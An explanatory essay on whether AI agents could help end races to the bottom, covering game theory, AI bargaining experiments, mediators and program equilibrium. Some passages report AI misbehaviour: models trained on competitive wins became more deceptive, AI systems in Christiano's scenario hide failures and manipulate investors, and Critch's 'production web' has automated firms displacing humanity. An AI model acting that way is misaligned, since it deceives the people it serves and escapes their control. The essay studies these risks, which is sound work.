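# AI-assisted coordination as an escape from races to the bottom

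## Races to the bottom, proxies, and the proposal that AI could help

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party gives up something that all of them value, because refusing to do so alone would mean losing. For example, trucking firms push drivers past safe hours to quote lower prices, and countries cut taxes and loosen regulations to lure businesses from each other. Once every competitor has made the sacrifice, they have all lost something they valued and are in about the same position relative to one another as before.

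Several researchers and organisations now propose that advanced AI could end many races to the bottom by making it easier to strike deals, keep promises, check compliance and design shared rules. The proposal is easiest to understand in light of two older ideas: a game-theoretic explanation of why these races are so hard to leave, and a worry about what happens when firms and governments pursue what they can measure instead of what people want.

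### From two firms to a thousand fish farms

The usual model of a race to the bottom is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In a version with two trucking firms, each can keep its drivers to safe hours (cooperate) or work them longer and undercut its rival (defect). The table shows each firm's result in arbitrary units, with firm A's first.

| | Firm B cooperates | Firm B defects |
|---|---|---|
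| **Firm A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Firm A does not know what firm B will do, but defecting gets it one unit more either way. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Neither firm has miscalculated, and the owners need not be especially greedy. Even an owner who would much prefer safe hours at both firms controls only one firm's choice.

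Two firms that compete month after month have an option the table doesn't show. Each can hold back as long as the other does, and retaliate if the other cheats. This works much less well when there are many firms. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives an example in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017, first written about five years earlier). A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste pollutes the water and lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm installs one, each earns $700 a month.

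Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. The others notice and begin to copy him. If *k* farms are running without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. An owner who switches off moves from 700 − *k* to 999 − *k*, a gain of $299 no matter how many others have already switched off. By the time four hundred have done it, Steve earns $600, less than he made when all the filters were on. The owners who still run theirs earn $300, and each of them would still gain $299 by switching off.

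Retaliation doesn't help, because an owner who switches off their filter to punish Steve costs him only $1, and costs every other farm on the lake $1 too. The underlying problem is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A filter costs its owner $300 and is worth $1,000 to the lake, but the owner gets only $1 of that.

Alexander's farmers try to solve the problem with a pact. Everyone except Mike agrees to run filters, but he then earns $999 while the others earn $699, and the pact unravels. Each owner wants a pact to exist but would prefer to be the only one outside it. Dividing the lake into private plots doesn't help either, because waste drifts across the boundaries. In the example, Steve solves the problem by declaring himself King of the Lake and threatening anyone who turns off a filter. Alexander's real-world parallel is the collapse of the northern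 cod fishery. Environmentalists had warned of the collapse, but fishermen kept fishing because their competitors would have taken whatever they left.

In a later essay, "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Alexander grouped the lake with arms races, sweatshops, and families who take on a second job to outbid each other for houses near good schools. He called them all multipolar traps, meaning races to the bottom with many participants, none of whom can escape alone. He took the name "Moloch", the god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and it has since become a common nickname for the pattern. In these traps, people compete for something, and one of them finds a way to improve their chances by giving up another value. Those who give it up prosper, the rest must copy them or drop out, and this repeats until they have given up every value that can be traded for an advantage.

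The world has not reached that point. Alexander gives four reasons: there are spare resources, there are physical limits to how hard people can be pushed, firms and politicians often win by giving people what they want, and people coordinate through laws, norms and institutions. He expects technology to weaken the first three, so a great deal would depend on coordination. The argument fits best where competition is close to perfect and any firm that bears an avoidable cost fails. Most firms have more slack, and Alexander separately lists examples, such as scientific publishing, where weaker competition produces waste rather than ruin. Still, if he is even roughly right about the direction of change, better ways to coordinate would be very valuable.

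### What happens when the measure comes loose

One of Alexander's four reasons can fail even when the level of competition stays the same. He imagines an Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans, who will stop buying if the quality falls too far. If the growers discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes the drinkers ill without their knowing the cause, selling coffee and pleasing customers, which used to be nearly the same activity, now differ a little, and the growers make their money from the selling.

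The *target* of an activity is what people actually want from it, such as lasting learning from a school. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the target, such as a test score. In a *proxy-optimizing economy*, firms and AI systems earn rewards based on proxies and keep optimizing them after the proxies stop tracking the target.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known description of such an economy in the first part of "What failure looks like" (2019). He contrasts two jobs. One is persuading Bob to vote for Alice, which someone can do by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. The other is helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice. That job offers no quick measure of success to learn from, so the helper has to understand what would make the help good. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it speeds up the first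 kind of job far more than the second. Christiano assumes throughout that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what its principal (the person or organization it acts for) wants.

In his story, people respond by building proxies for what they care about and handing them to AI systems. Police forces aim for fewer complaints and a stronger sense of security, and eventually achieve both by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Investors want to do good with their profits, and their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have. For some time people notice these problems and patch the measures. Then the patching becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people leave that to trial and error too, using yet another measure to judge the results. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because most of the visible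 measures are improving and people really do get richer for a while.

Some experimental evidence supports the early steps of this story. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, write sales pitches from real product descriptions. Simulated customers, played by another model, chose between two competing pitches, and El and Zou trained the writer on the winners. They did the same with election messages and social media posts, and in all three tasks they instructed the models to stay truthful. Under one training method, the Llama model's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version at a rate about 6 percentage points above an even split, and the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. On social media, the Qwen model gained 7.5 points, while the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to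 4.79%.

Harmful behavior rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons that El and Zou report, although the absolute rates are low and the Llama model's social media posts became more accurate with training. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 cases, so the sales advantage was not purely an artifact of simulated customers. The most telling detail seems to be that the simulated customers saw the pitches but never the product description, so the seller faced no penalty for a false claim that sounded good. The coffee growers were in the same position with their pesticide.

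Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, gives competition a larger role. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells the story of a "production web". Software companies sell an AI management assistant that is good enough to replace managers, and eventually some chief executives. Companies that do not automate fall behind. The automated ones trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction and robotics, until they need no input from companies outside their network. They also sell people so many cheap goods that it is very hard to make a legal case that they are doing harm. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

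Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try to keep up. In the last version, some countries loosen their rules to attract the new companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow or fall behind. He calls the process "agent-agnostic" because the story ends the same way each time. It matters little who takes which step, since competitive pressure to produce will lead somebody to take it. He proposes two kinds of remedy. One is to give each AI system strong preferences against pushing humans aside. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure through more cooperative ways of interacting. He thinks both are valuable and probably necessary, though he and Christiano disagree about how far well-aligned systems would coordinate on their own.

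The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such an economy is likely. His reply to Christiano, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treats the story as a claim about delegation, which economists have studied at length. A delegate whose knowledge and actions are hidden from the principal will capture some extra income, and the principal will get somewhat less than they hoped for. Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in step with the activity. If people delegate twice as much and get twice the value, they lose about twice as much and still come out ahead. Christiano's story requires losses to grow faster than gains until people are worse off than before, and Hanson knows of no support for that in the literature. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational delegates, yet the losses in them tend to be modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who must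 choose advisers, and says it is far from obvious that the child does worse as the available advisers get smarter.

Critics replied that economists' models rarely cover the case in question, where the delegate is more intelligent than the principal. One critic looked for a model with a limited principal and a perfectly rational delegate in the five review papers Hanson had cited, and found none. The critics also argued that the models' conclusions may not hold if the assumptions change, and that the delegate's extra income is too narrow a measure of what could go wrong.

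The reply weakens Hanson's appeal to the literature, but it does not supply the missing evidence for Christiano. Hanson's own list of what makes delegation go badly includes hidden actions and noisy information about outcomes, which may matter more. Going by that list, the monarch's trouble would come less from clever advisers than from having no way to tell good advice from bad, which is close to Christiano's original worry.

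### Two faults that look alike

The fish farmers and the coffee drinkers both end up with something they did not want, but for different reasons. People often call both cases Moloch, though Alexander's FAQ lists coordination problems and lack of information as separate ways that markets fail.

In an *incentive fault*, everyone can see a better outcome that no one can reach alone. The shopkeepers on a street may all want Sundays off. If they all closed, they would sell about as much in six days as they now sell in seven, but a shop that closes alone loses its Sunday trade to the others. The shopkeepers all know that closing together would be better, and anyone who walks past can see whether a shop has kept an agreement to close.

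In a *measurement fault*, nobody can reliably tell which outcome is better. Suppose a man with a bad back has to choose between a course of exercises and a course of massage. He cares about how his back will be in five years, and backs often improve by themselves. He will probably judge by how he feels after the third session, which is a proxy. This can happen without a rival or any temptation to cheat, because even an honest therapist may not know which treatment is better.

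One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that agreements took no money or effort to make and were enforced automatically. The shopkeepers would solve their problem by signing one, but the man and his therapist still couldn't solve theirs, because they don't know what the agreement should require.

Schools that compete for pupils on exam results have both faults. Each head teacher may think the drilling has gone too far but be unable to cut it while nearby schools carry on. This is an incentive fault, and a pact to cap drilling hours could fix it. The other fault is that no school has a good measure of what its pupils will still know at thirty, which makes it hard to know how low to set the cap. Because some exam practice teaches pupils things, a pact that every school kept could still leave them worse taught.

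Christiano's picture has the same mixture. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asked why people would not stop once the proxies began to mislead them, and gave several reasons. One is a collective action problem, in which a company or government that gives up its proxy-chasing AI loses ground to those that keep theirs. Another is ambiguity about whether the new arrangement is better or worse. A further reason, which is neither of the two faults, is that some people benefit from the current arrangement and will resist change. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019 while US officials were trying to regulate it.

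It can be hard to tell which fault a case involves. Clarke offered predictive policing as an example of a collective action problem. Police departments in the United States use algorithms that are biased against people of color, and a chief who saw the problem and stopped using them would probably see reported crime go up, which would do some harm to the chief's career. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, was not sure that the example worked. He did not know whether people, on reflection, would choose higher crime and higher costs with only human bias over lower crime and lower costs with a biased algorithm. Clarke conceded the point. Perhaps nobody had established that dropping the algorithms would be an improvement, so the case may not be a trap that everyone wants to leave.

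An agreement is the natural way to fix a problem caused by incentives, but if the problem is caused by measurement, someone first has to work out what the parties should agree to.

### The proposal

Even when everyone knows what an agreement should say, people still have to find partners, negotiate, and enforce it. Economists call the costs of doing this *transaction costs*. On the lake, somebody would have to bring a thousand owners together, settle the terms, inspect the filters, and deal with Mike.

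Boycotts are hard to organize for the same reasons. In another example from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a company called Wanda's Widgets has a million customers who each pay it $100 a year, and it earns an extra $10 million from a practice that all of them find appalling. The only rival charges $150. A customer who switches pays $50 more and costs Wanda $100, too little for her to notice. More than 100,000 customers would have to leave before the practice stopped being profitable, and they have no easy way to find each other or to be confident that the others will leave too.

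The hope is that AI changes this. Its advocates do not usually set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need four:

1. Races to the bottom persist because deals are costly to find, trust, check and enforce.
2. AI lowers those costs.
3. When the costs are low enough, the parties will strike the deals.
4. The deals will concern what people want.

The plainest statement of the second step is in the thesis for the Scaling Trust programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. In it, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs, and looks forward to AI agents that cheaply mobilise, negotiate and verify on people's behalf. He pictures many agents, each holding its own principal's private information, rather than a single all-powerful system. The agents are meant to represent their principals faithfully and keep aligning themselves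 to their principals' preferences, which is more or less the fourth step. Seb Krier, who writes on AI policy, has a related scheme in which people's AI agents would bargain with each other over externalities.

Forethought, a research organisation, is more interested in trust and checking. On its podcast, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss AI tools that would track how reliable people are, and automated arms inspections that could confirm a country was keeping to an agreement without revealing its secrets. They hope such tools will eventually become background infrastructure for public decisions.

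The careers organisation 80,000 Hours draws heavily on Forethought's work. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, it cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that when leaders go to war even though a settlement would have left every side better off, the cause is often difficulty in sharing information or making reliable commitments. One tool it describes is an AI negotiator that would simulate thousands of hours of bargaining and test a vast number of possible agreements before proposing one. 80,000 Hours calls the field immature and would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people in it for now. It argues for starting early because getting good verification tools even a few months sooner might allow rivals to settle critical safety commitments before anyone has built dangerous AI systems.

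## Bargaining: whether cheaper negotiation ends a race

Economists have for decades debated the third step of the proposal, that people will strike deals once deals are easy enough to make. The idea goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people could settle an externality without a regulator if bargaining were easy.

Suppose a bar plays live music underneath a flat. The music earns the bar an extra $200 a night, and the tenant upstairs would pay up to $300 for a quiet night. If the tenant has a right to quiet, the bar would have to pay her at least $300 to play, so it doesn't play. If the bar has a right to make noise, she can offer it $250 to stop, and it will accept because that is more than the music earns. The music stops in both cases, and the law only determines who would have to pay. Economists call this result the Coase theorem.

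The theorem requires that the bar and the tenant know which of them holds the right, since otherwise neither has anything to sell. Negotiating must also cost them less than the $100 they gain by agreeing, and someone must make the bar stop if it takes the money and plays anyway. The condition about rights also applies to software. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes work in which pairs of learning agents may be unable to reach the best joint outcome without property rights, because neither accounts for the harm it does to the other. Suitable payments between them can restore that outcome.

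AI bears mainly on the cost of negotiating.

### A market in nuisances

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the most detailed picture of what easy bargaining might look like. In it, everyone has an AI agent with detailed information about their preferences, even whether they mind loud music more on Sundays than on Saturdays. Suppose a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent broadcasts a high price for driving a diesel truck past the house, the neighbors' agents broadcast theirs, and the truck's agent compares the total "clean air fee" with the cost of another route. If one of the neighbors goes into labor, the agents drop their prices to clear her way to the hospital.

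The fee lets through the trucks that gain more from using the street than the residents lose, while a ban would stop essential and frivolous trips alike. Krier also thinks agents could organize people who are too scattered to organize themselves. The agents of 10,000 residents near a factory could agree on a single price for extra pollution almost instantly, whereas the customers of Wanda's Widgets had no way to coordinate like this.

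Another problem is that when a deal needs everyone's consent, each person can hold out for more. Krier's example is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and has to buy the agreement of every homeowner nearby. He proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays every owner the same price. Krier argues that owners would then have no reason to inflate their numbers, because doing so cannot raise the payment and might make the deal fail.

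This is right if the price comes from outside the club, for instance if the developer names a sum per home and the software reports only whether everyone accepts. But offering every owner the same price is an expensive way to buy consent. If ten owners have true minimums of $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000, the minimums add up to $550,000, but the developer has to offer all ten $100,000, or $1 million in total, to satisfy the last owner. If the site is worth $800,000 to the developer, the deal fails even though there was enough money to leave everyone better off. The club could pay each owner only their own minimum, but then every owner would have a reason to exaggerate it.

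Krier would also tax people on the value they claim for their property. At a rate of 1% a year, someone who claimed $10 million in order to block a building would owe $100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but someone who named the same price because they truly could not bear to lose the view would owe just as much. He would also make any group that vetoes a project reimburse the people who lose by the veto, such as tenants who go on paying higher rents, which would require somebody to work out how much those people had lost.

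Krier discusses several limits of the scheme. Bargaining can't decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He would begin with the rights that centuries of court decisions have produced, and leave changes to democratic politics. The starting point affects the outcome as well as who gets paid, because people can only offer money they have. If the bar holds the right and the tenant above it can't find $250, the music continues. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the cash. People also tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. For questions such as the character of a neighborhood, Krier would replace bids with equal votes.

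The scheme also depends on a state to enforce agreements. If the trucking company's agent agrees to the clean air fee and the company then refuses to pay, the residents need a court. No such court stands above the state itself, so people in power cannot credibly promise not to abuse that power later. Krier hopes that public records of prices and automated audits would discourage abuse. He does not try to price catastrophic risks. He wants the state to forbid acts such as releasing a pathogen, because a person who intends to do that is not seeking a deal.

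### How well AI delegates bargain

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more guarded about the same prospect in *The Coasean Singularity?*, though they expect AI agents to cut transaction costs dramatically. Because an agent costs little to run, it can start negotiating a summer rental eighteen months early, with many landlords at once.

However, making an action easier for one person can create problems for everyone else. When AI writes tailored cover letters with little effort from applicants, they send many more of them, and employers find it harder to pick out the right candidate. The effort of applying used to help show how much someone wanted the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making some actions harder again, perhaps by charging people to post. Sellers who face expert AI shoppers may also make their prices harder to compare. The economists leave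 the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

They also point out that an agent needs to know what its principal wants, which is much easier in some deals than in others. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and many other things, and may not be able to put all of them into words.

Experiments suggest that current models are already competent negotiators when the goal is clear. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between pairs of language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. One model played a buyer who knew how strong demand was, the other a seller who did not, and they had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The pairs reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available gains, before counting the cost of delay. The weakest models accepted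 contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

The models took about three rounds on average, where ideally rational bargainers would take 1.25. Under the discount rates that Liang and Xu imposed, this delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible gains. Those figures probably overstate the practical problem, since an extra round between two programs may take seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test. A more important limitation is that they gave every model the formula for its own profit, so the models did not have to find out what anyone wanted.

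For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would like to buy and sell, then let its Claude models trade on their behalf without further human input. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. One agent judged its user's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and he did not need a second.

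Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model negotiating for them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was $12. People still rated the two models' deals as equally fair. If participants cannot tell a good deal from a poor one on a used bicycle, they may struggle to judge a delegate that negotiates over something less familiar.

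People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better in Project Deal, but an experiment by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra suggests that instructions can matter a lot. They found that people vary significantly in their ability to make an agent pursue their aims, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025).

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups of three and compared AI that advised them with AI that acted for them. Proposals written by AI created more joint value than proposals written by people. When the AI only advised, though, people changed or ignored many of its suggestions and lost much of the benefit, so full delegates did better. Overriding the AI is usually a mistake in a game with defined payoffs, but in life it might be how someone stops the AI from buying something they already own.

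### Offers that only a mediator sees

Even a skilled delegate often faces a difficulty when negotiating with a rival, because making an offer reveals information. In the trucking example, firm A might be willing to limit its drivers to 50 hours a week if firm B does the same. If A tells B this and B refuses, B has learned how much slack A has and can use that to undercut it. Each firm may therefore wait for the other to make the first offer.

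Forethought has sketched an automated negotiation system that could help. Each side confides in its own AI delegate, which asks questions until it understands what that side wants and checks back when something important is unclear. The delegates talk to a neutral AI mediator, which may hear secrets from each side but must not pass them on. The mediator looks for terms that both sides would like and proposes them.

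The trucking firms could each send the mediator a conditional offer. Firm A submits "50 hours if B accepts 50 or fewer", and firm B submits "52 hours if A accepts 52 or fewer". The mediator asks B's delegate whether B would go down to 50 and, if the delegate agrees, announces a deal at 50. If the positions are too far apart, it announces only that there is no deal and deletes what the firms told it. Going first doesn't expose A, because its offer takes effect and becomes known only if B makes a matching one.

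The firms have to trust the mediator. One suggestion is to run it inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Forethought thinks current security is too weak for high-stakes negotiations and would start with small ones, such as agreeing on an office's temperature. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues more broadly that mediation should shape the design of AI agents, for the sake of fairness, efficiency and stability, and tries the idea out on automated bargaining.

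### Why some good deals still fail

A mediator that keeps secrets still relies on what people tell it, and people have a reason to lie to get a better deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no set of rules can fully solve this problem. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to themselves, when neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. If both can walk away and no outsider puts in money, no procedure will complete every trade in which the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

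Suppose that a buyer and a seller each value an item at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. They submit sealed figures to a mediator, which closes the sale at the midpoint if the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's. As long as the sale still goes through, the buyer gets a better price by offering less than their true value, and the seller by asking for more than theirs. When both respond to this as well as they can, one stable outcome is that the buyer offers two-thirds of their true value plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two-thirds of theirs plus $25. A buyer with a value of $64 then offers $51, and a seller with a value of $48 asks for $57, so they miss a sale that would have left them $16 better off in total.

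With these strategies, a sale happens only if the two values differ by at least $25. To find the loss, rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and call the gap between them *g*. For gaps in the buyer's favor, the probability density is 1 − *g*. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain per meeting would be

∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6,

or $16.67. If trades took place only when *g* was at least 1/4, it would be

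∫₁⸝₄¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 9/64,

or $14.06, about 84% of the maximum. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary, self-financing procedure does better in this case. The pairs miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the trades with the least at stake.

A more intelligent mediator cannot raise the 84%. It could get people to report honestly, but only by using a suitable price formula and promising in advance to refuse any deal worth less than $25. If the buyer admits to being willing to pay $64 and the seller to accept $48, the mediator has to declare that there is no deal, even though both would gain from trading. If it suggested $56 instead, later buyers would learn to understate their figures and later sellers to overstate theirs. A mediator that posts a price of $50 and asks each person for a yes or a no captures 75% of the maximum, and nobody has a reason to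 lie to it.

An outside subsidy would remove the problem. If the buyer paid the seller's value and the seller received the buyer's value, neither could gain by lying. But someone would have to cover the difference, which averages $16.67 per meeting, the same as the average gain from trade.

Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, treats private information as a serious obstacle to agreements generally. Forethought concedes in its sketch that parties will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator. One reply in discussion of the sketch was that reputation and repeated dealings should help, because someone who lies today may suffer for it in later negotiations. Another was that the theorem assumes perfectly rational players, while real people may be unable to calculate which lie would help them. Neither reply rests on a theorem, and the second seems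 weaker if everyone has an AI delegate to do the calculation.

Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the result depends on an assumption about how people value money. Fully efficient trade is possible if people are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. The theorem also doesn't apply when everyone knows that the deal is worth making. If the buyer's value is certainly above $60 and the seller's is certainly below $40, both will accept a posted price of $50. Many races to the bottom look more like this. For example, no owner on the lake doubts that a pact would be worthwhile. Private information is more likely to block agreements when the benefits are uncertain or when one side has to compensate the other.

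### When everyone has to sign

In ordinary markets, private information is less of a problem when there are more buyers and sellers, because a seller who asks too much loses the customer to someone else. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as their numbers grow.

However, AI agents do not necessarily achieve this by talking to each other. Imas and Krishnan, an economist and a blogger, gave each agent in a group one good, assigned it a different one to obtain, and let the agents barter. Small groups succeeded. With 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half obtained their assigned good, because each had to find another agent that both held that good and needed the one it was offering. Adding a central planner helped slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs also helped less than the experimenters had hoped, and the IOUs never became money, although the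 models said in conversation that money would be sensible. When the experimenters set up an exchange with money and prices, every agent succeeded. Easy communication was not enough without an institution to organize it, even though no agent in this market had any reason to cheat.

A race to the bottom is even harder to end through bargaining, because its participants are not interchangeable. If one fish farmer refuses to join the pact, the others cannot use another farmer's filter in place of his.

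*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyzes a race of this kind in which firms replace workers with AI. The workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces what people can spend. In an example with seven firms, automating a job saves a firm 70% of the wage, minus the cost of fitting AI to the task, which rises as the firm moves on to harder tasks. The layoff also reduces the firms' combined sales by 35% of the wage. That loss is spread evenly, so the firm responsible bears only 5% of the wage.

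Each firm does best by automating 65% of its jobs, whatever the others do. They would each earn more if they all stopped at 35%. The table shows the results of applying the paper's equations to a pact among some or all of the firms. Gains are relative to no automation, as percentages of a firm's original wage bill.

| | Jobs automated | Gain to each firm in the pact | Gain to each firm outside |
|---|---|---|---|
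| No pact | 65% | – | 1.6 |
| Six firms in the pact | 40% inside, 65% outside | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| All seven in the pact | 35% | 6.1 | – |

A firm that expects the other six to go ahead with the pact would rather stay out and earn 9.1 than join and earn 6.1. The six could threaten to abandon the pact unless the seventh signs, but they would then earn 1.6 instead of 4.8, so the seventh has little reason to believe them. The same reasoning is open to all seven firms, and none of the payoffs in the table depend on the cost of negotiating.

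Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider giving each worker an AI agent to bargain with their employer. If the agents won severance pay, firms would automate somewhat less. But most of the lost sales fall on rival firms, which have no part in that negotiation.

They give four reasons why the firms themselves could not reach a full agreement. First, any member would gain by breaking it. Second, the harm is spread over many firms, and Coase himself accepted that private bargaining fails in such cases. Third, firms cannot observe or verify how much work their rivals have automated, so they cannot write an enforceable contract about it. Fourth, automation is hard to reverse, so punishment for cheating would come too late. They conclude that incentives are the obstacle and would remain so "even with costless negotiation".

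This is a strong argument against relying on easier negotiation, but it's less decisive against AI-assisted coordination as a whole. A member gains by breaking an agreement only if nobody penalizes it, and the firms can't arrange penalties mainly because they can't see each other's automation. If AI tools let the firms verify each other's automation rates, and if agents could make binding promises, the firms could make an enforceable agreement. They would still have to deal with the firm that prefers to stay outside it.

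Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax on each automated job, equal to the harm the firm does to its rivals. In the seven-firm example, the tax comes to 30% of the wage, and each firm then chooses to stop automating at 35% without any agreement. The government would also need to know how much each firm had automated, but unlike a rival, it can demand payroll records and send in auditors.

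## Commitment: how AI agents could make binding promises

Suppose the two trucking firms find terms they like and both promise to keep their drivers to safe hours. The promise doesn't change the payoffs, so each firm still does better by cheating (3 instead of 2 if its rival keeps the promise, 1 instead of 0 if its rival cheats). Both firms can work this out before they sign, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

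A *commitment device* is anything that makes a promise credible by removing or penalizing the option to break it. The most familiar is a penalty. If a court fines a cheating firm 1.5 units, cheating an honest partner brings in 1.5 units instead of 3, and keeping the promise becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does. Escrow has the same effect. Each firm deposits 1.5 units with a third party in advance and loses the deposit if it cheats, so nobody has to collect a fine afterwards.

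The firms could also let a mediator plan their routes. Suppose the mediator announces that it will keep both firms to safe hours if both sign up, but will schedule longer hours for a firm's drivers if only that firm signs up. If B signs up, A gets 2 by joining and at most 1 by staying out. If B stays out, A loses nothing by joining, because the mediator does what A would have done anyway.

A firm could also visibly limit what it is able to do. Firm A could install scheduling software that cannot book a driver for more than 50 hours a week, and let B inspect it. If only A had such a limit, B could cheat and get 3 while A got 0, so the limit helps A only if it depends on B having one too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that legal contracts already have this form, since each party's commitment to honor the contract depends on the other's. Commitments of this kind can also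 hurt customers. The same paper describes how charging the monopoly price can become every seller's best choice when all sellers promise to match their competitors' prices.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists binding conditional commitments, repeated dealings and outside incentives as ways to sustain cooperation. Software could make binding commitments easier to arrange, because one program can read another's code before acting.

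### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which the players write programs to choose for them. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. Suppose each trucking firm submits this one:

*If the other firm's program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each firm gets 2. If firm A submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so B's program defects. A then gets 0 if its new program cooperates and 1 if it defects. Both are worse than 2, so A has no reason to switch, and the same goes for B. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*, meaning that no player can gain by replacing only their own program.

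In the ordinary game, A could get 3 by cheating while B kept cooperating. Here, any change A makes to its program also changes what B's program does.

The method also works for larger groups. In the seven-firm layoff example, each firm could submit a program that automates 35% of jobs if all seven programs match and 65% if they don't. A firm that submits any other program gains 1.6% of its wage bill instead of 6.1%. The programs automatically carry out a threat that the seventh firm would otherwise have had little reason to believe.

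Tennenholtz proved that programs like these can support any outcome that gives every player at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to punish them. Some of these outcomes are very uneven. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates only 60% of the time (AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026)). With the trucking payoffs, the first player averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first accepts this because if they submitted any other program, the second player's program would always defect, leaving the first with 1. Constant defection by both is also an equilibrium, so players who can make reliable commitments still have to agree on an outcome.

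### What if the programs differ by a comma?

Exact matching breaks easily. If B's programmer adds a comment, both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. They also defect if one firm writes the same rule in different words, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Firms could keep a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs to include. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of exact-matching programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

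Their alternative is a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proofs are sound, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate back. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself.

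Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the circularity. *C* stands for the statement "both programs cooperate", and □*C* stands for "there is a proof of *C*".

1. If there is a proof of *C*, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This follows from reading their code, so the logical system can prove that □*C* implies *C*.
2. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove that □*C* implies *C*, it can also prove *C* itself.
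3. A proof of *C* therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The argument depends on what the programs do, so differences in spacing and wording no longer matter, and the two programs can even be in different programming languages. Real programs can't search forever, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that the programs still cooperate when each searches only proofs up to some sufficiently large length.

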